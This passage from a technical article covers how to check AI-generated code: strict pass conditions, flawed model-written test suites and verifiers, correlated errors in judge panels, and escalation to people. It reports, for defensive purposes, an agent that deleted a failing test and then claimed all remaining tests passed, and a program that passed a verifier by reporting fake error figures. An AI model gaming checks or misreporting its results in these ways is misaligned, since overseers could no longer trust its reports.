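```python
passed = (
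    len(expected_tests) > 0
    and set(results) == expected_tests
    and all(r == "pass" for r in results.values())
    and tested_commit == commit_under_review
)
```

Here `results` maps each test's name to its outcome. The check doesn't pass if a test is missing or skipped, if the report is empty, or if a result comes from an older commit. If a test can run only on some systems, the team has to remove it in advance from the expected list for the other systems.

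Widely used benchmarks have lacked these conditions. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that write verifiers, checked the existing verifiers for 267 tasks and had to exclude 45 of the tasks. In 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, the program that reads the test output counted skipped tests as passes. In another task, the test browser could fail to start, and the verifier counted the absence of a warning as a pass. In SWE-bench, an empty report could receive full credit, so a patch that changed nothing passed.

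A list of expected tests also catches an agent that removes a test. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), an agent that had repeatedly failed to repair one test case deleted it, and its final report showed that 100% of the remaining tests passed.

With the stricter check, crashes and timeouts unrelated to the work also block correct changes. If 2% of runs don't finish for these reasons, a harness that would otherwise fail 5% of correct work will fail about 7%. Adding a third outcome, "no verdict", still blocks the merge in these cases, but the team knows to rerun the missing tests instead of looking for a bug in the code.

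### Raising a model checker's threshold

A team can make any model checker that gives a score stricter by raising its passing threshold. This also works for a yes-or-no checker if the team can read the probability the model assigns to "yes". *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts the model's answer as "yes" if that probability is above one half, but a team can require 0.9 instead.

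Raising the threshold moves the verifier along the earlier ROC curve toward the corner where nothing passes. The figures below are invented but show the typical pattern. They cover 1,000 changes, of which 200 are broken.

| Score needed to pass | β | α | Broken changes that pass | Correct changes that fail | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30% | 5% | 60 | 40 | 0.65 |
| 0.70 | 15% | 12% | 30 | 96 | 0.73 |
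| 0.90 | 5% | 35% | 10 | 280 | 0.60 |
| 0.97 | 2% | 70% | 4 | 560 | 0.28 |

Each successive step adds more false alarms for every missed failure it prevents: about 2 from 0.50 to 0.70, about 9 from 0.70 to 0.90, and about 47 in the last step. If a missed failure is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the team should stop at 0.90, even though J is highest at 0.70.

Raising the threshold makes the verifier accept less faulty work but reject more correct work, without improving its ability to tell the two apart. Faulty work that the verifier scores at 0.99 will pass at any practical threshold, so catching it requires a better verifier. The team also has to choose the threshold using labeled work from its current generator.

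### Model-written suites that reject correct programs

Test suites written by language models are often far too strict. Chen and colleagues had models write suites for HumanEval's 164 problems from the task descriptions alone. They ran the suites on 1,560 correct and 904 wrong solutions, using EvalPlus as the ground truth. Depending on the model, the suites rejected 58–92% of the correct solutions. The models judged solutions much more accurately by reading them than by writing tests.

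The main cause was wrong expected outputs. In a closer study of Qwen2.5-14B's test suites, 70% ran properly but failed the reference solution because the model got an expected output wrong, and only 9% crashed. Similarly, *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that about half of the tests generated with other tools and models failed when run, perhaps mainly because their expected results were wrong.

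Chen and colleagues then ran each suite on a known-correct solution and discarded the suites that rejected it. This reduced false rejections to 5% or less, but only 5–39% of the suites remained.

| Author of the suites | α before | β before | J before | α after | β after | J after | Suites kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.9% | 6.3% | 0.27 | 4.3% | 17.4% | 0.78 | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.8% | 3.4% | 0.39 | 1.4% | 8.1% | 0.91 | 39.0% |
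| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.9% | 2.4% | 0.08 | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.86 | 13.4% |

The screen made the suites far more useful but raised their average miss rate, because many of the discarded suites had caught wrong solutions only by rejecting nearly everything. The surviving suites may also cover easier problems, so the before and after columns are not perfectly comparable.

The screen can also let through test suites that check almost nothing. Few of Mistral-7B's suites passed the screen, and a quarter of those that did accepted every solution. On average, the suites that passed caught only 54% of wrong solutions.

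Most of the suites did not have to be discarded. Chen and colleagues kept the inputs that the models had chosen and replaced each wrong expected output with the one a known-correct solution returned. For Qwen2.5-14B, this raised the share of usable suites from 20.7% to 69.0%, and these still caught about 95% of the wrong solutions. The number of usable suites rose even more for weaker models, by a factor of up to 10.6. The models therefore chose revealing inputs well but often computed the wrong outputs for them. Most of the suites that remained unusable required the code to raise errors that the task description never mentioned, which new output values can't fix.

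Both remedies need a correct solution, and a team working on a new problem may not have one. A single input with a hand-checked answer helps, but less. The low false-rejection rates also depend partly on which solutions were tested. Qwen models wrote both the suites and most of the solutions, and when solutions from another model family replaced the original ones, the screened suites' false-rejection rate rose from 1.0% to 6.4%.

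In the main experiments, models wrote each test suite in one attempt without reasoning first. Reasoning narrowed the gap between judging and writing tests for Claude Opus but did not help GPT-5.1.

### Verifiers that reject everything

VerifierBench covers newer models and a wider range of work. An agent receives a task's instructions and environment and writes a program that should accept any valid solution and reject any invalid one. Yin and colleagues ran these programs on 4,993 hidden cases for 222 tasks. The tasks involved calling software tools, changing the state of a simulated service, or fixing code.

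All 19 models produced verifiers that were better at rejecting invalid work (79.2–96.3% of cases) than at accepting valid work (21.1–70.2%). GPT-6 Astra had the highest J, at 0.62, with verifiers that accepted 67.4% of valid cases and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones.

In the records of nine models, verifiers that rejected every case for their task accounted for 87.9–96.0% of all false rejections. In a separate set of GPT-6 Astra runs, between 68 and 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything. A team that tested such a verifier only on invalid solutions would see no errors. On tasks that changed a service's state, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted none of the deliberate attacks and only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

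A single unnecessary rule can make a verifier reject every valid solution. In one banking task, the verifier rejected any solution that used a tool outside its permitted list. The list left out a harmless query for looking up a customer's past disputes, which all nine valid solutions used. In a shopping task, the verifier identified office items by keyword but had no keyword for headphones, so it miscounted the items and rejected every valid solution.

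The agents had usually tested their verifiers, but their tests could not reveal these unnecessary rules. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers in detail. For eight of them, the agent had tried only solutions that the unnecessary rule happened to allow. For the other eight, no valid solution had passed, and the agents submitted the verifiers anyway, admitting in their final messages that this test was incomplete.

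When Yin and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high for tool-calling tasks in one setup, its verifiers missed more failures. They accepted 128 invalid cases they had previously rejected, and rejected only three they had previously accepted. They also accepted 63 more valid cases, and J, averaged over tasks, rose by about 0.04. A team that looked only at J would therefore have chosen the version that missed more failures.

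### Twenty-eight defects in one set of verifiers

Human-designed verifiers can be too strict as well. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, tested whether coding agents could revive old scientific software or rebuild industrial programs from public specifications. They found 28 defects in their own hidden verifiers. Of these, 24 caused correct work to be rejected and two caused wrong work to be accepted. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model.

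The researchers had checked each verifier on a reference program, but the program and the grading formulas could share the same assumptions. They therefore solved every case with the method that the specification required agents to use, and found four accuracy thresholds that this method could not meet.

In another case, three models produced identical currency figures that differed from the reference, which had applied a scale factor that the specification never defined. Such agreement is a reason to investigate, but not proof that the reference is wrong. On another task, four programs agreed, but the reference was right.

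One of the two defects that let wrong work through was a tolerance in a circuit-design task. The task required success on at least 90% of 13 designs, so 12 correct designs earned full marks even when the verifier had proved the thirteenth wrong. The other defect was in a fluid-dynamics task, where the verifier accepted a program's own report of its error when it should have calculated the value from the program's output. A 134-line program that simulated nothing got through by copying the formulas for the answers from the specification and reporting zero for that error.

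People are less likely to notice a missed failure than a false alarm, so the ratio of 24 to 2 does not show that false alarms were twelve times as common. The researchers first took the fluid-dynamics scores as evidence that the models could build real solvers, but later withdrew that claim.

### What known-good and known-bad work can reveal

Testing a verifier requires both known-good work, which reveals false alarms, and known-bad work, which reveals missed failures. Using only one kind is not enough, because a verifier that rejects everything scores perfectly on known-bad work, as does one that accepts everything on known-good work.

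| Defect in the verifier | Case that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Rejects everything, or expects a wrong answer | One known-good solution |
| Accepts only solutions like the reference | Correct solutions that take a different approach |
| Sets a threshold that correct work can't reach | A solution that follows the specification's own method |
| Accepts everything | One known-bad solution |
| Passes when no work was done | The untouched starting files |
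| Trusts figures that the work reports about itself | A bad solution that reports good figures |
| Contains a check that never affects the verdict | A known-bad solution that only this check should reject |

Yin and colleagues tested for the last defect by applying mutation testing to the verifiers. They made 1,410 changes, each removing or weakening one check, and required every change to alter the verdict on at least one case. If no verdict changes, either the check does nothing or the team has no case whose verdict depends on it.

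When a model writes the tests, a team should first run the suite on a known-good solution and correct any wrong expected outputs, then run it on known-bad solutions. If the team runs the known-bad solutions first, a suite that rejects everything will at first look excellent, even though its miss rate is meaningless.

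## Cross-checking with several verifiers

A single check will miss some faults, however strict a team makes it. A second verifier can catch some of these, and how many depends on how the team combines the verdicts and on whether the two verifiers miss the same faults.

### Rules for combining verdicts

Suppose two verifiers each have β = 10% and α = 5%, and a change is rejected if either verifier rejects it. A broken change then gets through only if both verifiers miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens to 10% × 10% = 1% of broken changes. But a correct change now has two chances to be rejected, so the combined α rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

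Two verifiers rarely make independent errors. The correlation coefficient φ measures how far their errors coincide. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the verifiers always err on the same items. Two verifiers with the same β both miss a fault with probability

β² + φβ(1 − β)

At φ = 0.39, the pair misses 1% + 3.5% = 4.5% of faults, over four times as many as independent verifiers would. The value 0.39 is only an example, taken from Kohli's study of language models, described below, which did not involve checking tests.

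The table compares four rules, all using verifiers with β = 10% and α = 5%.

| Rule | β, independent | α, independent | β, φ = 0.39 | α, φ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Two verifiers, fail if either fails | 1% | 9.75% | 4.5% | 7.9% |
| Two verifiers, fail only if both fail | 19% | 0.25% | 15.5% | 2.1% |
| Three verifiers, fail if any fails | 0.1% | 14.3% | 2.7% | 9.9% |
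| Three verifiers, majority vote | 2.8% | 0.7% | 8.1% | 3.9% |

The correlation between pairs of verifiers does not fully determine the results for three. The correlated figures in the three-verifier rows are therefore based on a beta-binomial model, in which some items are harder than others for all three verifiers.

Majority voting looks best when errors are independent, because it reduces both missed faults and false alarms. With correlated errors, it misses 8.1% of faults, not much better than a single verifier. A team that mainly wants to avoid missing faults should let any verifier block a change and accept the extra false alarms.

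Correlation reduces the missed failures a second verifier prevents and the false alarms it adds by the same proportion, provided φ is the same for both kinds of error. In a batch of 1,000 changes with 200 broken, an independent second verifier that can block changes prevents 18 missed failures and adds 38 false alarms. With φ = 0.39, it prevents 11 and adds 23. In both cases, the team gets about two extra false alarms for each missed failure it avoids.

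### Rechecking only one kind of verdict

A second verifier can recheck only the changes that the first one passes. The final verdicts are the same as under "fail if either fails", because a change that has already failed stays failed. This can lower β but not α. In the batch above, the first verifier passes 780 changes, of which 2.6% are broken. Rechecking them lowers the broken share of the final passes to 0.3% if the verifiers' errors are independent and 1.2% if φ is 0.39.

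Rechecking only rejected solutions, as the small mathematics checker TinyV does, can lower α but not β. It usually raises β, because each wrong solution the first verifier rejected gets another chance to pass.

Xu and colleagues trained TinyV on 159,000 examples, half correct answers and half wrong ones. It takes the problem, the reference answer and the model's answer, and outputs "True" or "False". They used it to reward Qwen2.5-7B in training, which raised the model's average score on four benchmarks from 51.82% to 54.46% and added 6% overhead to training. Most of the gain came from a benchmark they had built from hard-to-check answers, where the score rose from 58.64% to 68.68%. On the AMC contest problems, the score fell by about a point. They had chosen training problems on which the rule-based checker was known to reject correct answers, so using TinyV on a more typical set of problems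 would probably help less.

Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has reported how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. That rate matters more when few of the original rejections are mistaken. Suppose a rechecker misjudges 5% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones (α = β = 5%). In Xu and colleagues' data, 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct, so for every 1,000 rejections this rechecker would restore 366 correct answers and accept 31 wrong ones. If only 2.5% of the rejected answers were correct, it would restore 24 correct answers and accept 49 wrong ones.

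*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model to estimate α during training. The small model rechecks a random sample of the rule-based checker's rejections, about 10% according to Gupta and Joshi. For example, if the checker passes 600 answers and rejects 400, the small model might recheck 40 rejections and overturn 8. That suggests 80 mistaken rejections in all, and an α of 80 / (600 + 80) = 11.8%. The estimate assumes that every answer the checker passes is correct and that the small model is right whenever it overturns a rejection.

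Cai and colleagues then use the estimate to correct the training updates. They give each attempt that passes a weight of α and each attempt that fails a weight of α − 1. A right attempt passes with probability 1 − α, so its average weight is

(1 − α)α + α(α − 1) = 0

A wrong attempt passes with probability β, and its average weight is

βα + (1 − β)(α − 1) = −(1 − α − β) = −J

Training therefore pushes the model away from wrong attempts, in the same direction as with a perfect verifier but with strength J. Computing the weights doesn't require an estimate of β. But the derivation assumes that the verifier's errors are random, so the weights don't protect against a feature that makes wrong answers pass.

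In one experiment, the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats. According to Gupta and Joshi, correcting for the checker's errors raised the trained model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With the natural errors of real verifiers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Gupta and Joshi also report that the correction failed in Zhu and Kang's experiments with wrong answer keys, even when it used the true error rates.

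### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli also measured how much the errors of the nine models in the panel described earlier overlap. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main experiment, each judged 1,000 items from the language inference dataset MNLI. Kohli recorded which items each model got wrong and calculated φ for all 36 pairs of models. The values averaged 0.391 and ranged from 0.161 to 0.603.

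The previous section's formula for converting overlapping tests into independent ones also works for judges. For the nine models, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five of them would provide 1.96 on average. At the same correlation, no number of judges could provide more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

Kohli repeated the test on two more language inference datasets and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses.

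| Dataset | Majority vote of nine | Best single judge | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. But Kohli needed the correct answers to identify the best member, and a team without labels would have to guess which judge that was. On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random.

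Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average φ to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI to 69.2%.

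Kohli's result suggests that a second and third checker from other companies may add little to the first. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that a checker from another family catches more of a generator's mistakes, because they compared checkers with generators, whereas Kohli compared judges with one another.

Some of the correlation may reflect ambiguous questions. On 22 of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, fewer than half of the 100 human annotators had chosen the answer that counted as correct. But ambiguity can't explain all of the correlation, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

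Kohli did not test judges that evaluate code or test results, and notes that the errors of such judges may be more strongly or more weakly correlated than those in the study. A team therefore can't assume that the errors of its own verifiers correlate at φ = 0.39.

### Shared mistakes in programs and models

Software engineers encountered correlated errors decades before language models. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program and take a vote, assuming that programs written independently will fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986. They had 27 versions of one program written from the same specification at two universities and ran each on a million test inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. Writing programs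 separately is therefore not enough to make their errors independent, perhaps because the same cases are hard for everyone.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models often give the same wrong answer. They compared 71 models in pairs on one set of multiple-choice questions. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a set with more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

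Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes coincided, even across different companies and architectures. Replacing two weak checkers with two strong ones may therefore help less than their individual accuracy suggests.

A checker that solves the problem itself and compares answers will miss a failure whenever it makes the same mistake as the generator. Suppose the checker is wrong on half of the questions that the generator got wrong, and when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. The checker then misses 50% × 60% = 30% of the generator's errors. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, often overrating those from its own company the most.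 It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were incorrect.

A panel's majority vote can be wrong even when at least one member is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option.

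Models that all get a question wrong don't always give the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models answered wrongly. On some of these, every model chose the same wrong option, while on others their answers varied widely. If models give different wrong answers, comparing them can at least reveal a problem. But if verifiers return only "pass" or "fail", two that overlook different faults in the same program return the same verdict.

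### The case for panels

PoLL, a 2024 method that uses a panel of smaller models, outperformed single large judges on six datasets, according to Kohli. Kohli argues that this is compatible with the nine-judge results because PoLL compared its panel with the average judge, not the best one. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a team that can't tell which judge is best. Once the team has enough labeled cases to find out, using only the best judge may be cheaper and more accurate.

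Disagreement within a panel can also indicate that its verdict is less reliable. On MNLI, the majority was right on 63.1% of the items where the nine judges disagreed, compared with 90.9% where they were unanimous. A team could therefore pass only outputs that every judge approves, although even these need occasional audits.

CARE, another method for combining judges' scores, is designed to account for the influences that judges share. Kohli reports that it reduced errors in the combined scores by up to 25%. Gupta and Joshi add that it beat majority voting on most benchmarks and blocked two stock phrases that had fooled individual judges.

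Kohli expects such methods to hit the same limit as simpler ones, but did not test CARE. The closest method in Kohli's study gave less weight to judges with correlated errors. On RewardBench, it closed about a fifth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved, but on AlphaNLI it did worse than a simple majority vote. Dawid–Skene estimation and weighting by accuracy were more stable but helped even less. So it is unclear how much better aggregation can help. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either approach as a reward in training.

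### Measuring the overlap

A team can measure φ by running its verifiers on the same known-bad cases. Suppose there are 200 cases, each verifier passes 20, and 9 pass both. With independent errors, only about 2 would pass both. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

φ = (9/200 − 0.10²) / (0.10 × 0.90) = 0.39

This estimate is rough. The 95% interval for the share that passes both verifiers is about 2.4% to 8.3%, so φ could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.8 even if each verifier's β were known exactly.

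When either verifier can block a change, the 9 cases that both missed matter more than φ, because they give the combined miss rate, 4.5%, without assuming independence. The team should measure false alarms separately, on known-good work, because two verifiers may overlap more in one kind of error than in the other. Kohli's φ combines all errors, which is another reason not to apply it directly to missed failures.

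### Running the code as well as reading it

Two checks that work differently may miss fewer of the same faults. The faulty function `common`, which should return a sorted list, passed tests that used only small numbers. Another such test would probably miss the fault too. A model that reads the code could detect that the last line discards the order. If the model misses this, running the function with [6, 8, 1] as both arguments would still reveal the fault.

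A weaker check can be the better addition if its errors are different. When two verifiers have different miss rates, both miss a fault with probability

β₁β₂ + φ√(β₁(1 − β₁)β₂(1 − β₂))

Suppose a test suite misses 10% of faults. Adding a second suite that also misses 10%, and whose misses correlate with the first suite's at φ = 0.6, would lower the miss rate to 6.4%. Adding instead a model that reads the code and misses 25%, with φ = 0.1, would lower it to 3.8%. These values of φ are invented, and the team would have to measure the real ones on its own known-bad cases. It would also have to compare false alarms, since a weak model may reject many correct changes.

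Running the tests and having a model read the code can still lead to the same mistake. If the requirement is ambiguous, the test writer and the model may misread it in the same way. Shared mistakes may also become more common if the model sees the test results before giving its verdict, because it could repeat them. The model should therefore judge the code before it sees the results.

### Comparing programs with each other

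Differential testing runs two or more programs on the same input and compares their outputs. It doesn't need an expected answer, so it can use far more inputs than a person could check by hand. For `common`, a tool could generate thousands of pairs of lists and check the function against a slower version that loops through both lists and sorts the result.

Comparing the outputs of two programs misses a fault if no input triggers it or if both programs return the same wrong output. Knight and Leveson's result shows why a second, independently written program is not a complete safeguard. But two programs that fail on the same input may return different wrong outputs, in which case the comparison still reveals a problem.

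The second program can also be the version from before the change. The team then expects some outputs to differ and looks for differences that the change should not have caused. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) mentions several tools that apply related ideas to automated bug fixes. Patch-Sim compares how the program runs with different patches, and Poracle checks that a patch preserves the program's behavior outside the part it repairs.

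False alarms occur when a task allows more than one correct output. For example, two correct programs might list equally good routes in a different order. The team can reduce false alarms by sorting unordered results before comparing them or by checking only the properties that the specification requires.

### Separate agents for tests and repairs

A coding agent that writes both a patch and its test can make the same mistake in both. Suppose a function fails only on an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case may change how the function handles other lists and then test only those, so the test passes but the bug remains.

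Tao and colleagues use a separate agent to write the test. This agent sees the issue and the original code but no patch. A harness accepts the test only if it runs properly and fails on the original code, then freezes it so nobody can weaken it later.

The repair agent writes its first patch from the issue and the original code. If the patch fails the frozen test, the agent sees the test's output but not its code, and can revise the patch up to five times. It may also submit a failing patch if it thinks the test is wrong. The final patch counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's official tests, which neither agent sees.

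In one issue from the web framework Django, the program was supposed to reject an argument of the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only if the argument was not empty, so an empty list was accepted. The frozen test used an empty list and failed, and the repair agent corrected the condition.

Whether the tests helped depended on who wrote them. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified for a repair agent based on Qwen3.5-35B, before and after its training for this work. The second column gives the share of issues where the test failed on the original code and passed with the reference fix.

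| Source of the test | Valid tests | Issues solved, untrained repair agent | Issues solved, trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate test | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| One of the official tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The untrained Qwen model's tests did more harm than good. A bad test can reject a correct patch and lead the repair agent to replace it with a wrong one, so a second verifier with many false alarms can make the final patches worse. Training the test agent made its tests helpful overall, although more than a third were still invalid.

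The results don't show how much of the gain came from separating the agents. Tao and colleagues compared the arrangement with a repair agent working without a separate test, not with a single agent that writes a test and then can't change it. The extra test and revisions also used more computing. Because the official tests have gaps, some of the issues counted as solved may not be.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that separate agents can also misread an issue in the same way. In their main experiments, both agents started from the same Qwen model. Using one model for both roles can still help. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both the tests and the repairs, the share of issues solved rose from 81.5% to 85.7%.

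On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, the same arrangement raised GPT-5.6 Sol's result only from 61.6% to 62.3%. Feedback from official tests raised it to 73.4%, so the agent could have fixed many more issues with better tests. Tao and colleagues suggest that one test covers too little of these tasks. A typical SWE-bench Pro issue has three official fail-to-pass tests, compared with one in SWE-bench Verified. A patch can therefore pass the test agent's test and still leave other parts of the issue unresolved.

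## Resolving conflicting signals and escalating to people

When two verifiers disagree about a change, at least one of them is wrong. The rules in the previous section settle every disagreement in advance, for example by rejecting any change that fails either verifier. This is quick but discards correct work. A team can often find out which verifier is right by reading a log, rerunning a test or asking a person.

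### Kinds of conflict

| Conflict | Possible causes | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The summary reports a pass, but the raw log shows a failure | Misreported result, or a log from another commit | Exit codes and per-test results for this commit |
| The same test passes in one run and fails in another | Flaky test, or a fault that appears only sometimes | Logs of every attempt |
| The tests pass, but a model reviewer objects | Test gap, or a false alarm by the reviewer | The program's output on an input the reviewer expects to fail |
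| One model judge passes the work and another fails it | A mistake by either judge, or an unclear requirement | The requirement, and a test that would settle the point |

In each case, the team blocks the merge until the conflict is resolved, then re-examines the most direct evidence. If that doesn't resolve it, the team reruns the checks on the same commit and escalates any remaining conflict to a person.

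Teams can resolve many conflicts by reading the log, without taking a vote or estimating a probability. If a report shows all of a shop's tests passing but the log lists the refund test as failed, the log is right unless it comes from another commit, since the report is only a summary of the log.

A rerun has to use the same commit, since otherwise a new result could come from new code. The team should add the new result to the record and keep the earlier one. Retries can hide intermittent faults, so one pass after one failure doesn't rule out a fault in the change. The team should look for the cause of the failure, such as a lost network connection, and escalate if it can't find one.

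When a model reviewer rejects code that passes its tests, the team can often test the objection. If the model claims that a function will fail on an empty list, someone can run that case and compare the output with the requirement. The result is stronger evidence than the model's explanation alone. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models both reject correct code and accept wrong code, and warns that their explanations may not justify their verdicts.

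Asking models to resolve the conflict among themselves may not help either. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) had models from different providers review patches for 12 GitHub issues and rule on the reviews. Of 40 completed runs, 4 ended with a patch that passed the hidden tests, and all 4 had already passed before the review. The review changed no outcomes, but the sample was small and the issues were not new, so this doesn't show that model review is useless.

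### What a disagreement is worth as evidence

Suppose 200 of 1,000 changes are broken. The team's tests have a miss rate β of 10% and a false-alarm rate α of 5%, and a model reviewer has a β of 30% and an α of 10%. If the tests and the reviewer make errors independently, the changes divide as follows.

| Tests | Model reviewer | Broken | Correct | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Approves | 6 | 684 | 0.9% |
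| Pass | Objects | 14 | 76 | 15.6% |
| Fail | Approves | 54 | 36 | 60.0% |
| Fail | Objects | 126 | 4 | 96.9% |

A passing change has a 2.6% chance of being broken, based on the tests alone. The reviewer's objection raises this to 15.6%. But 76 of the 90 objections to passing changes are false alarms, so a developer who handles them one by one may soon start dismissing them out of habit.

The same result follows from multiplying odds. The odds of a fault before any check are π / (1 − π), where π is the base rate of faults. A pass from the tests multiplies them by β / (1 − α), and an objection from the reviewer multiplies them by (1 − β) / α, each with that verifier's own rates:

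0.25 × (0.10 / 0.95) × (0.70 / 0.10) = 0.184

Odds of 0.184 correspond to a probability of 15.6%. The last factor is 7 because the reviewer objects to broken work seven times as often as to correct work. The factor would be 1 for a reviewer that objects at random, so its objection would not change the odds.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the tests' errors, both among broken changes and among correct ones. If they instead correlate at φ = 0.39, the previous section's example value, the reviewer objects to only about 3 of the 20 broken changes that pass the tests, along with 56 correct ones. A change that passes the tests but draws an objection then has a 5.6% chance of being broken. The other 17 broken changes pass both checks.

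A team can avoid the assumption by keeping a record of past conflicts. If people have resolved 100 cases where the tests passed and the reviewer objected, the share that turned out to be broken is a direct estimate of the chance that the next such case is broken, as long as the generator and both verifiers stay the same.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a change is broken. Merging it costs pC on average, where C is the cost of a merged fault. Rejecting it costs (1 − p)F, where F is the cost of discarding a correct change. Sending it to a reviewer who never errs costs R, the price of a review. Review is therefore the cheapest option when

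R / C < p < 1 − R / F

Suppose a review takes 1 hour, merging a fault loses the team 20 hours and discarding a correct change loses it 5. The team should then escalate changes with a chance of a fault between 5% and 80%. In the table above, these are the changes with either kind of conflict, 180 of the 1,000. The team merges the unanimous passes and returns the unanimous failures to the generator.

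The time lost to a fault varies from change to change. In payment code, it might be 200 hours, which lowers the limit to 0.5%, so even a unanimous pass needs human review. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes that a responsible person decide, based on the change's importance and complexity, whether the model's review is enough.

Real reviewers miss some faults. If they miss a share m, the expected loss from a review is R + pmC, and a review beats merging only when p is above R / [(1 − m)C]. With m = 50%, the lower limit in the example doubles to 10%. An objection that implies a 15.6% chance of a fault still justifies a review, but one that implies 5.6% does not. When the tests fail and the model approves, the expected loss at this miss rate is 7 hours for a review, mostly from missed faults, and 2 hours for rejecting the change. A team with unreliable reviewers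 should therefore reject the change in this case.

### *Trust or Escalate*: a threshold with a guarantee

Some model judges can estimate their own confidence, which can also be used to decide what to escalate. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for judges that predict which of two responses people prefer. The judge decides only when its confidence is above a threshold set using labeled data.

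The method measures confidence by simulating human annotators. The judge gets up to five examples of one annotator's choices and estimates the probability of each choice for a new pair of responses. It repeats this with examples from other annotators, usually for five annotators in all, and averages the probabilities. If the five probabilities for response A are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.74.

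Judges were badly overconfident without this step. On one dataset, the step reduced GPT-4-turbo's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its agreement with people, from 0.217 to 0.095. But the error also fell to 0.113 when the examples had random labels, so most of the gain there did not come from imitating real annotators.

The next step sets the threshold using a calibration set, typically 500 pairs that people have labeled. The method starts with a threshold near 1 and gradually lowers it. At each level, it counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs the judge would decide, and calculates an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. It keeps the last threshold before the bound exceeds the rate the user allows.

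For example, a user may allow 10% disagreement and accept a 10% risk, called δ, that the calibration set is misleadingly favorable. If the judge would decide 100 of the labeled pairs and is wrong on 5, the bound is 9.1% and the threshold is acceptable. With 6 errors, the bound is 10.3% and the threshold is too low. The observed error rate has to be well below the allowed one, but the required margin shrinks as the labeled set grows.

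The cascade applies this to several judges. Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, judges each pair first. Pairs on which its confidence is too low go to GPT-3.5-turbo, and those still undecided go to GPT-4-turbo. Each judge has its own confidence threshold, set on the labeled pairs that the earlier judges left undecided. Each of the three judges gets a third of δ, so the chance that any of them exceeds the allowed error rate is at most δ. The cascade's overall error rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. People judge the pairs that remain undecided.

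The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the judges agree with the human majority on at least the target share of the pairs they decide. Jung and colleagues tested this with δ = 10% on 1,000 random splits of each dataset into calibration and test sets. The last column shows the results for GPT-4-turbo alone, using a threshold that looked good enough on the calibration set but had no safety margin.

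| Dataset | Target agreement | Pairs the cascade decided | Target met | Target met without the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 47.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 54.4% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 56.5% |

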